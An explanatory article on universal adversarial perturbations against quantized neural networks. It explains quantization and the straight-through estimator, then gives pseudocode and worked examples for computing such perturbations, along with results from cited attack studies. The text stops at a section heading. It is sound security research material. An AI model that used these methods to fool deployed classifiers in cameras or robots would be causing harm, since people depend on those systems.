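# Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Quantized Neural Networks

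## What are universal perturbations and quantized networks?

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single pattern of small changes that makes a neural network err on many different inputs. An attacker computes it once and adds it to every image or sensor reading the network receives. A quantized network stores its numbers in few bits to save memory and energy. Such networks run on phones, cameras and microcontrollers. Quantization may not protect a network from adversarial perturbations, even though they consist of small differences and rounding discards small differences.

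### From one bad input to many

Most experiments on this question use image classifiers. A standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier F turns x into ten probabilities, and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest probability. C(x) is the true class of x.

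The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, to lower the loss, while an attacker changes only the input to raise it.

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network misclassifies, f(x + δ) ≠ C(x), even though the perturbation δ changes no entry of x by more than a fixed amount ε, the L-infinity budget. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) gives ε = 8 as a common choice when colours run from 0 to 255, so a colour value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108.

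A per-input attack computes a fresh δ for each x. A UAP has to make do with one δ for all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for it: the perturbation must stay within its size limit, and for an image drawn at random the network's label must change with at least some chosen probability. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, compare with the true class instead, which gives the definition used from here on:

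‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and f(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for many inputs x.

A per-input attacker chooses δ after seeing x, whereas a universal attacker chooses δ before knowing which x it will be added to. At the same budget, the best possible per-input attack therefore fools the network on at least as many inputs as the best possible UAP, since it could always use the UAP's δ. So a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a given input also covers UAPs. But a successful per-input attack is little evidence that any single pattern would work across inputs, and most experiments on quantization use per-input attacks. Matachana and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody before them had analysed how robust compressed networks are to UAPs.

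### Why the attacker of a small device wants a universal pattern

An attacker computes a UAP by making many passes over a set of sample images, on any machine they choose. Applying it to a CIFAR-10 image then takes only 3,072 additions and a check that each colour value is within its permitted range. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, a new image requires no further optimization and no gradient. The attacker can therefore prepare the pattern in advance and apply it to images that did not exist at the time, a point that *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) also stresses.

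This is a large advantage on small devices. A camera on a moving vehicle captures a new scene many times a second, and a per-input attacker would have to compute a new perturbation for each one on hardware that can barely run the network itself. Matachana and colleagues say they study UAPs because the attack needs no computing power on the device.

The pattern can also be physical. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker for a camera lens that adds the same disturbance to every picture the camera takes. With the sticker in place, a classifier mistook an unaltered keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints and at most scales.

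### Storing a network in few bits

A full-precision network stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, so a million weights take 4 megabytes. At 8 bits the same weights take 1 megabyte, and at 1 bit they take 125 kilobytes. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, mention a typical microcontroller, the STM32F4, with at most 2 megabytes of permanent storage and 384 kilobytes of working memory.

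Quantization also reduces computation. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) say in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for multiplying matrices by a factor of 16. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, estimate that each multiply-and-add step uses about 20 times less energy. In practice, designers typically go down to 8 or 4 bits, according to *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026). Researchers often go lower, to 3, 2 or 1.

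With b bits a stored value can take at most 2^b levels, so every number has to move to a nearby level. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a bit-width of n, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, use the uniform quantizer

Q(x, n) = round((2^n − 1)x) / (2^n − 1).

The formula stretches x onto a scale from 0 to 2^n − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and shrinks the result back. Here is what happens to 0.40:

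| Bits | Levels | Gap between levels | 0.40 on the stretched scale | Rounded | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.004 | 102.0 | 102 | 0.400 |

(It is luck that 0.40 sits exactly on a level at 4 and 8 bits. The worst error is half the gap, or about 0.033 at 4 bits and 0.002 at 8.)

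Real values do not all lie between 0 and 1, so practical quantizers first divide by a scale factor and often add an offset, then clip whatever still falls outside the range. Non-uniform quantizers typically space their levels more closely near zero, where most weights lie. Matachana and colleagues use a non-uniform quantizer whose levels are sums of powers of two, so the table above describes their networks only roughly.

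### Which numbers get rounded, and when

A network computes with weights, which are fixed after training, and activations, which are the intermediate results each layer passes to the next and change with every input. A designer can round only the weights or round both. Bernhard and colleagues call rounding both full quantization.

Rounding weights and rounding activations have quite different effects on security. Rounding the weights happens once and produces a slightly different network, which processes its inputs as finely as before and so does not round away a perturbation. Rounding the activations happens again for each input, at the points the perturbation passes through on its way to the output. Lin and colleagues concentrate on activation quantization for this reason. Coarse arithmetic could remove a perturbation only by rounding the activations, so a study of a network with 2-bit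 weights and 32-bit activations cannot show whether this happens.

A network labeled "2-bit" may also have some layers at higher precision. Matachana and colleagues keep the first and last layers at 8 bits, and Bernhard and colleagues leave the input and final layers unquantized. A perturbed image therefore first passes through a layer with higher precision than the network's nominal bit width.

A network can be quantized after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished network. A small set of unlabeled images, usually 500 to 1,000, is enough to estimate the range of the activations, and Nagel and colleagues find that in most cases this method keeps an 8-bit network close to its original accuracy. At 4 bits and below, the errors can become too large, particularly for activations. Designers then turn to quantization-aware training, which applies the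 rounding while the network learns so that training can find weights that still work after rounding.

Bernhard and colleagues and Matachana and colleagues apply the rounding during training. That makes sense for 1 to 4 bits, but an 8-bit network in a product may well have been rounded after training.

### The straight-through estimator

Quantization-aware training has a problem with the slopes used in gradient descent, the method by which a network learns. For each weight, the training program computes the slope, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if the weight moved a little, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It computes the slope by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between the weight and the loss.

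Rounding is a step function. At 2 bits, every value between about 0.17 and 0.50 becomes 0.333, so changing 0.40 to 0.41 doesn't affect the output, and the slope there is zero. At the edge of a step, the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Training computes a weight's gradient by multiplying slopes together, so a single zero makes the gradient zero and the weight never changes.

The straight-through estimator gets around this by rounding as usual in the forward pass but acting as if the rounding had slope one in the backward pass, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe the method under this name and call it a heuristic. In Nagel and colleagues' version, the slope is one for values inside the quantizer's range and zero for values that it clips.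 Abushahla and colleagues explain that the program also keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, so that small updates can add up until the rounded weight moves to the next level.

Treating the slope of rounding as one is inaccurate, but it works well enough for training. An attacker who wants the slope of the loss with respect to the input faces the same staircase wherever the network rounds its activations. This can lead to gradient masking, where gradients vanish or are misleading, so gradient-based attacks fail even though small changes to the input could still cause errors.

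### What the attacker has to work with

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network under attack, including its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the source, and uses it on another, the target.

White-box access is often a realistic assumption for networks on devices, since the attacker can buy the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks, reports that an automated tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 top mobile apps. However, the same review notes that methods that extract a model by reading it from memory or inferring it from side effects of the computation often fail on real apps, though they work in the laboratory.

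An attacker who has the model file still cannot compute gradients directly, because TensorFlow Lite, a common format for mobile models, does not support it. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presents a tool that converts such models back into a form that does, and the tool succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models.

Transfer attacks matter when extraction fails, or when the attacker has one version of a network and wants to break another. Matachana and colleagues describe how an attacker can take a compressed network from a device and use it to attack the full-precision version running online, or use the full-precision version to attack the devices. Bernhard and colleagues consider the second direction the most natural for embedded systems, because many products build on well-known architectures, so the attacker knows the network's design but not how the manufacturer quantized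 it.

### Keeping score

Studies in this field use three main measures of success.

The universal evasion rate is the share of all inputs that the network misclassifies after the attacker adds the UAP. If the attacker wants the network to output a particular class, the targeted success rate is the share of inputs that the network assigns to that class. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly. On the same inputs, the universal evasion rate and adversarial accuracy add up to 100%.

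None of the three measures is necessarily zero without a perturbation. The evasion rate counts every wrong answer, including those the network would have given anyway. In the experiments of Matachana and colleagues, the 2-bit network classifies 90.47% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its evasion rate starts at about 9.5%. Their full-precision network, at 94.02%, starts at about 6%. A gap of three or four points between their evasion rates may therefore come entirely from the difference in clean accuracy. The targeted success rate includes images that really belong to the target class, so with ten classes of equal size it starts at roughly 10%.

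Other studies use metrics with different baselines. The "fooling rate" of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is the share of images whose predicted label changes, so it starts at zero. *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks* (Shrestha and Großmann, 2024) measures adversarial accuracy only on images that both the source and target networks classified correctly before the attack, so that accuracy starts at 100%.

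Suppose a network classifies 905 of 1,000 images correctly, and a UAP makes it misclassify 500 of those without changing its 95 original mistakes.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal evasion rate | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Fooling rate | 0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial accuracy, all images | 90.5% | 40.5% |
| Adversarial accuracy, only images first classified correctly | 100% | 44.8% |

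The network and the attack are the same in every row.

### The case for coarse arithmetic

Lin and colleagues write that "small perturbations should be denoised with low-bit representations". Suppose an attacker with a budget of 8 colour steps out of 255, or about 0.031, pushes a value in the quantizer above from 0.40 to 0.431. At 8 bits the value moves from level 102 to level 110, so the whole change survives. At 4 bits the stretched value rises from 6.0 to 6.47, which still rounds to 6, so the change disappears, as it does at 2 bits and 1 bit. On this reasoning, each bit that a designer removes widens the gaps between levels and lets quantization remove larger changes. A UAP should be weakened more than most perturbations, since the attacker fixed it in advance and cannot adjust it to values that happen to lie near the edge of a step.

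## How is a universal perturbation computed?

An attacker starts with a blank pattern, δ = 0, and improves it on sample images until it fools enough of them. The original method searches for the nearest decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's predicted class changes. Most later methods follow the gradient of the loss instead, which is much faster. The main study of UAPs on quantized networks uses a gradient method.

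### The original method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build up the pattern one image at a time:

1. Start with δ = 0 and choose a target fooling rate, say 80%.
2. Take the next sample image x. If the network already gives x + δ a different label from x, leave δ alone and go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra push r for which f(x + δ + r) ≠ f(x). Length here is ordinary Euclidean length.
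4. Replace δ by δ + r, then project it back into the budget.
5. After each pass over the images, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it exceeds the target, and make another pass if it doesn't.

Projecting δ means replacing it with the closest pattern within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each entry to the range [−ε, ε]. If ε = 10, an entry of 13 becomes 10 and an entry of −4 stays the same.

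Step 3 requires most of the computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use DeepFool for this step, an earlier algorithm that treats the network as linear near the current image, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. A single pass over 10,000 images can require running DeepFool up to 10,000 times.

The loop is not guaranteed to reach its target, as Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training*. A change that pushes one image over a boundary may push another back, and clipping can undo part of either push. The loop also stops at the first pattern that is good enough, so the result depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their images five times and got five different patterns for the same network. The patterns were nearly perpendicular, with normalized inner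 products of at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

They computed each pattern from 10,000 training images in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ε = 10 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. On 50,000 new images, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for a network called VGG-19 to 93.7% for the smaller VGG-F. It was 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest network in the test. For every network, the fooling rates on new images and on the images used to make the pattern differed by less than two percentage points. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. A pattern made on VGG-19 had a fooling rate above 53% on every other network they tried.

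The loop is still in use, with a version of step 3 that takes less computation. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), which attacks a network intrusion detection system, goes through the samples in the same way but takes one gradient step of fixed length for each sample on which the pattern does not yet fool the system.

### Climbing the loss in batches

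Shafahi and colleagues drop the boundary search. They freeze the network's weights and look for the δ that makes the average loss as large as possible:

maximize (1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Like training, the attack proceeds in small steps, one batch of images at a time:

```
δ ← 0
for each pass over the sample images:
    for each batch B:
        g ← Σ over x in B of ∇δ min(loss(x + δ), β)
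        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip every entry of δ to the range −ε to +ε
return δ
```

The vector g holds one slope per input value, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. A positive slope means that raising this value in all the images of the batch would raise their total loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every entry of δ moves up or down by the same step α. With α = 1 and ε = 8, an entry reaches its limit after eight steps in the same direction. (On a network that rounds its activations, the attacker needs some substitute for the true gradient.)

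Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap β, one image whose true class has a probability close to zero could dominate the sum, even though the network already misclassifies it. Shafahi and colleagues use β = 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001. An image past that point contributes no gradient, so only the other images affect the direction of the update. On one ImageNet network, Inception-V3, the attack did better with this cap than without it.

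Two of the papers contain misprints. Matachana and colleagues, who use this method to attack quantized networks, say that they maximize the loss, but they print the update in the direction of −Σ∇L(xᵢ + δ), which would lower it. The ascent form above is correct; *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), for example, prints the same kind of update with a plus sign. Shafahi and colleagues reprint the original loop with the test in step 2 reversed, so that it would push only the images that δ already fools.

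The minus sign does belong in the targeted version. To make the network answer "ship" whatever it sees, the attacker computes the loss as if "ship" were the true class of every image, and then lowers it:

δ ← δ − α · sign(Σ ∇δ loss(x + δ, target class)).

Everything else stays the same. Matachana and colleagues compute one such pattern for each of the ten classes.

Taking the sign of the gradient makes the attack much stronger. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, using 5,000 sample images and ε = 8. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.56%, sign steps to 13.79%, and Adam, a standard optimizer that also rescales the gradient, to 13.30%. Methods that rescale the gradient were also less sensitive to step size. Adam remains popular for this purpose. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), for example, uses it on the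 whole training set to compute one fixed disturbance for a surgical robot's camera images.

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues gave both methods the same 5,000 images and ten passes, with ε = 10:

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without a perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy, original method | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, batch gradient method | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, original method | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
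| Time, batch gradient method | 482 s | 953 s |

The limit of ten passes may have hurt the original method's results, since it is supposed to run until it meets its target. But by then it had already used six to twenty times as much computing time, so more passes would hardly have made it competitive.

Matachana and colleagues also say that the gradient method is guaranteed to converge, which slightly overstates the case. Shafahi and colleagues mention a guarantee for ordinary gradient steps that shrink over time, but their ImageNet experiments use sign steps with a step size of 1.

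Sign steps have a weakness, too. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate it with two successive batches whose gradients include these four entries:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, first batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
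| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign of the summed gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Entries 1 and 4 have by far the largest slopes, and yet they do not move, because a tiny slope of the opposite sign cancels each of them. Larger batches would help, but Liu and colleagues found that very large ones produce patterns that work less well on new images. Their solution is to run through many small batches with a provisional copy of δ, add up the raw gradients along the way, and take the sign only once at the end. Over five ImageNet networks this gave an average fooling rate of 95.93%, against 82.46% for the original method. (They call the cancelling "gradient vanishing" and give "quantization error" as one of its causes, by which they mean the information lost in taking the sign. That error has nothing to do with the precision of the network under attack.)

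### A classifier with three weights

A pattern fixed in advance can fool a network on most images. For a linear classifier, such a pattern almost always exists. For example, a classifier with three inputs and the weights w = (1, −2, 0.5) computes the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃, and it answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

An attacker with ε = 0.1 who wants to turn A into B should lower the inputs with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, each by the full budget:

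δ = −ε · sign(w) = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1).

The score then changes by −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other pattern within the budget lowers it further. And since the change does not depend on x, every input loses the same 0.35. Here are five inputs of class A:

| Score before | Score after | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | B (wrong) |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | B (wrong) |
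| 0.3 | −0.05 | B (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | A |

The pattern causes errors on three of the five class A inputs. It shifts class B inputs in the same direction, which makes them harder to misclassify. For example, a B input with a score of −0.2 moves to −0.55. If there are also five B inputs with the mirror-image scores, the universal evasion rate over all ten is 30%. A per-input attacker could reach 60% by pushing the A inputs down and the B inputs up. With a larger budget, the per-input attacker reaches 100%, but the universal attacker never exceeds 50%, because a pattern that causes every A input to be classified as B leaves every B input correctly classified.

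The original method's shortest push works less well on this example because it exceeds the budget. For the input with a score of 0.3, the shortest push to the boundary is −(0.3 / 5.25) · w, or about (−0.057, 0.114, −0.029), where 5.25 is the sum of the squared weights. Clipping the middle entry to the budget of 0.1 brings the score back up to about 0.03, so the answer is A again. A later pass has to lower the score further using the other two entries.

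The gradient method reaches the best pattern on its own, and a small initial shift decides which class it favours. With cross-entropy, an input's gradient grows with the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. At δ = 0, the gradients of the mirrored A and B inputs are equal and opposite, so the total gradient is zero. If δ then shifts all scores slightly towards B, the A inputs come closer to the boundary and their gradients grow, while the B inputs move away from it and their gradients shrink. The next step therefore goes further towards B, and this continues until every entry of δ is at its limit. An initial shift towards A would have led to the opposite pattern, with A as the favoured answer.

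A small pattern can have a much larger effect on a classifier with many weights than on one with three. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights of equal size but different signs. A pattern that matches all the signs shifts the score by 3,072 equal contributions. If the pattern's signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, typically leaving about √3,072, or 55. The matched pattern is therefore about 55 times as strong as random noise of the same size. This is why a network can be quite robust to noise of a given size and still break down under a UAP of the same size.

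### Dominant labels and shared directions

With more than two classes, each class i has its own weights wᵢ, and δ adds the same amount, wᵢ · δ, to that class's score for every input. The class with the largest wᵢ · δ therefore gains on all the others. As the budget grows, a linear classifier assigns more and more inputs to this class. Even if every input ends up there, only those that belong to the class are classified correctly, which is a small share when there are many classes. With ten equally common classes, 90% of the answers are wrong, and with 1,000 classes 99.9% are.

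Real networks show a similar pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the UAP to ImageNet images and recorded the label that GoogLeNet most often gave to each class. Most classes led to one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm did not target any particular label. They guess that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. The linear example suggests a simpler reason, that a fixed pattern adds roughly the same evidence to every image. Shafahi and colleagues' strongest attack on their CIFAR-10 network is consistent with this. It reduced accuracy to 9.2%, close to the 10% that a network would score by always giving the same label.

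In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) gave the network DenseNet-121 a UAP computed for it, without a photograph. The network classified the pattern as "safe" (a strongbox) and cropped regions of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". So the network can recognize objects in a UAP that looks like noise to a person. According to earlier work described in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the UAP dominates the network's prediction so much that the photograph underneath acts somewhat like random noise.

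Deep networks are not linear, of course, and Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) measured how far the linear picture holds. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, they strip a trained network of its nonlinear parts, which leaves one large matrix of weights U with a row uⱼ for each class. They then apply the formula for a linear classifier:

δⱼ = ε · sign(average of the other rows − uⱼ).

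This takes seconds and needs no images or iteration. It gives one pattern per class, so the attacker must know which class an image belongs to, or settle for preventing the network from predicting a particular class. At ε = 10, these patterns had fooling rates of 34% to 51% on five ImageNet networks, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations.

They also show where the linear approximation fails. On VGG-16, a per-input attack that treats the network as linear around each image fooled it 99.43% of the time. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead of the nearest one lowered this only to 96.23%, but using a single linear approximation for all images lowered it to 46.00%. Treating the network as linear everywhere therefore loses about half of the attack's success, and the iterative methods recover most of it.

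Those methods exploit the fact that different images have similar weak directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest push across the boundary for each of many images and found that these pushes span far fewer independent directions than random vectors do. They then drew a random combination of the 100 most important directions. Without any optimization, it fooled a network called CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length and 85% for an optimized UAP. They estimated that if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, a universal pattern would need to be at least ten times as long as theirs.

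Gupta and colleagues found the same on a small network for handwritten digits. Random combinations of the five leading directions had an average fooling rate of 36%, and a plane fitted 38 of 81 boundaries between pairs of classes almost perfectly. In a network trained to resist per-input attacks, the fooling rate was only 1.7%, and a plane fitted none of the boundaries well. The shared directions disappeared along with the vulnerability, which suggests that the two are connected.

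Some attacks now compute a universal direction directly. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* collects the gradients of many samples in a matrix and derives the direction from it in closed form, which takes less computation than repeated gradient steps.

### Stronger attacks and weaker attackers

Recent work has made universal attacks stronger, or has reduced what the attacker needs to know. The main weakness of the batch gradient method is its appetite for images. Zhang and colleagues reran several attacks with 10,000 and with 500 ImageNet images, at ε = 10. Averaging their results over five networks, each attacked with a pattern made on that same network, gives these fooling rates:

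| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| Batch gradient method (Shafahi and colleagues) | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| Gradient aggregation (Liu and colleagues) | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| Dynamic maximin optimization (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.9% | 92.3% |

(The original method does worse in this rerun than in the paper that introduced it.)

Dynamic maximin optimization is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Before each update of δ, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the network and adjusts its weights in ten small steps to lower the loss on the current batch. The attacker then alters the images in ten further steps, again to lower the loss, and finally changes δ to raise the loss on the adjusted network and images. The permitted adjustments start small and grow with each pass. A perturbation computed this way relies less on the quirks of a few sample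 images, which explains why the gain is much larger with 500 images than with 10,000. With plenty of images there is little left to gain, and the method is level with the 95.93% that Liu and colleagues report for their own method.

This method takes about 2 hours 21 minutes for VGG-16, compared with 28 minutes for the batch gradient method. The attacker also needs the full set of weights and some images, but no labels, because the network's predictions on clean images serve as labels. The method could be difficult to apply to a network extracted from a device. If the network is 2-bit, each weight has at most four possible values, and the attacker would have to decide what a "small adjustment" of those weights means.

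Lee and colleagues compute a UAP without real images. Their attack needs the weights of a network, which can be a substitute for the real target. It searches for a pattern that produces very large activations in the network's convolutional layers, which scan an image for local features. These activations tend to outweigh whatever the photograph contributes. Earlier attacks of this type used random noise as sample images. Lee and colleagues instead use crops of the UAP itself, to take advantage of the objects hidden in it. In each round, they add noise to the current pattern, cut out ten random regions, enlarge them to full size, and then rotate, rescale or shuffle them. Crops that the pattern has hardly affected so far get more weight in the next update.

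At ε = 10, this gave an average fooling rate of 89.95% on five ImageNet networks, a few points below the attacks that use real images. It often did better than those attacks on networks the attacker had not seen. A pattern made on ResNet-152 averaged 79.28% over the five networks, compared with 74.09% for gradient aggregation with real photographs. A pattern made on MobileNet-v3-Large, an architecture designed for phones, had a fooling rate of 90.39% on that network at ordinary precision.

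Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to choose some of the settings, so the attack is data-free only after someone has tuned it. It also nearly failed on DeiT3, with a fooling rate of 9.54%, even though they had made the pattern on that network. DeiT3 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has almost no convolutional layers.

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) use a genetic algorithm instead of gradients in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*. A population of 50 candidate patterns evolves over 64 generations. Each candidate's score is its misclassification rate on 64 images, minus a penalty if the pattern is too large. High-scoring candidates become parents, and a child takes each of its values at random from one parent or the other, with a few values mutated. The images change every four generations so that the population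 does not adapt to one batch. The attacker needs labeled sample images and roughly 200,000 predictions from the network (50 × 64 × 64), but not its weights or gradients. This would be useful against a network whose rounding makes the gradient unreliable.

The pattern lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, the network used to breed it, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on a vision transformer. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the attack has no strict L-infinity budget. The average squared change is below 50, or about 7 colour steps per value, but a single value can change by as much as that pixel typically varies between photographs, which is far more than 10 steps.

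It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from evolution. In the illustrated run, the misclassification score was 0.516 in the first generation, when the candidates were little more than random noise, and 0.547 in the last. Over a run, the length of the pattern fell from about 110 to 40. The search therefore mainly reduced the size of the pattern while keeping the damage roughly the same. That is useful to an attacker, but it is not the same as finding a direction that fools the network on almost every input.

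Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues ran their attacks only on full-precision networks. Matachana and colleagues attacked their quantized networks with the older batch gradient method. With thousands of sample images, this method comes within about four points of the best attack in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so its age alone should not distort the results much. But it depends on the sign of every slope, and a wrong slope moves an entry of δ as far as a right one.

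## How large may the perturbation be, and why does rounding not remove it?

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single input value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A budget of ε limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so the attacker may move all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by the full ε at once. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify having a budget on the grounds that a small enough change should leave the image's true class the same, so a new answer from the network must be a mistake. They also warn that real attackers don't respect such limits; a sticker on a camera lens, for example, exceeds them. Still, a network that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

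### The budgets on one scale

Some studies count colour steps from 0 to 255, and others first divide the colours by 255, so that 10 steps become 0.039. A third measure is Euclidean length. If every entry of δ is at +ε or −ε, the length is

‖δ‖₂ = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d,

where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55.4, so a perturbation at the full budget of 10/255 has a length of about 2.2.

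| Study | Images | Attack | ε, scale 0 to 1 | ε, colour steps | Length at full budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernhard and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | per-input | 0.030 | 7.65 | 1.66 |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | per-input | 0.031 | 8 | 1.74 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | universal | 0.031 | 8 | 1.74 |
| Matachana and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | universal | 0.039 | 10 | 2.17 |
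| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | ImageNet | universal | 0.039 | 10 | 15.2 |
| Shrestha and Großmann | CIFAR-10 | universal | 0.1 | 25.5 | 5.54 |
| Shrestha and Großmann | MNIST | universal | 0.6 | 153 | 16.8 |

(MNIST is a set of grey 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The ImageNet length assumes the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels.)

The last two rows describe a much stronger attacker than the rest. Shrestha and Großmann wanted an upper limit, so they distorted the images as far as they could while a person could still recognize them. With a budget of 0.5 or more, a per-input attacker can turn every MNIST digit into a uniform grey square. A universal attacker can't do that, because δ adds the same amount to a given pixel whether it holds ink or background, and with a budget of 0.6, ink and background still differ by at least 0.4. Much of the perturbation is also lost because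 nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and can't go outside that range.

On CIFAR-10 this loss is small. For an attack that moves every value by 0.03, the formula gives a length of 1.66, and Bernhard and colleagues measured an average of 1.65.

Universal attacks tend to use larger perturbations than per-input attacks. Shafahi and colleagues note that universal attacks on ImageNet typically use ε = 10, while a per-input attack often does considerable damage with ε = 2. Some studies limit the perturbation's Euclidean length instead. In addition to L-infinity patterns, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed UAPs with a Euclidean length of at most 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 4% of the length of an average image. These UAPs may change a few pixels a lot, but their length is about half of what ε = 10 permits. They fooled six networks on 82.0% to 90.3% of new images, about as often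 as the L-infinity patterns did.

The same ε probably makes an attack easier on large images than on small ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and attacked networks trained at each. At higher resolutions, attacks computed separately for each image needed less distortion per pixel to reach a given success rate. The paper leaves open whether this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or from the networks.

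### Step size and budget

The step size of an iterative attack is a separate setting from its budget. The per-input attack that Lin and colleagues call PGD takes steps of one colour level, ten of them for a budget of 8. When Shafahi and colleagues train a network against UAPs, they step by the whole budget and then clip, so with a budget of 8 an upward step moves an entry from −8 to 0, or from 0 to 8.

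Shrestha and Großmann use ε for the step size in their UAP algorithm (0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST) and ξ for the perturbation budget (0.1 and 0.6, respectively). Mistaking ε for the budget would make the CIFAR-10 attack seem ten times weaker than it was. Their one-step per-input attack has budgets of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on MNIST, at most half the UAP's, so any comparison of the two attacks partly reflects their different budgets.

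The budget is also only an upper limit. When Bernhard and colleagues attacked the full-precision network in many small steps, the perturbations had an average length of 1.17, compared with 1.65 for the one-step attack, because not all entries reached the limit. The many-step attack still did more damage. The network classified 7% of the images correctly under it and 12% under the one-step attack.

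### Small changes add up before anything rounds them

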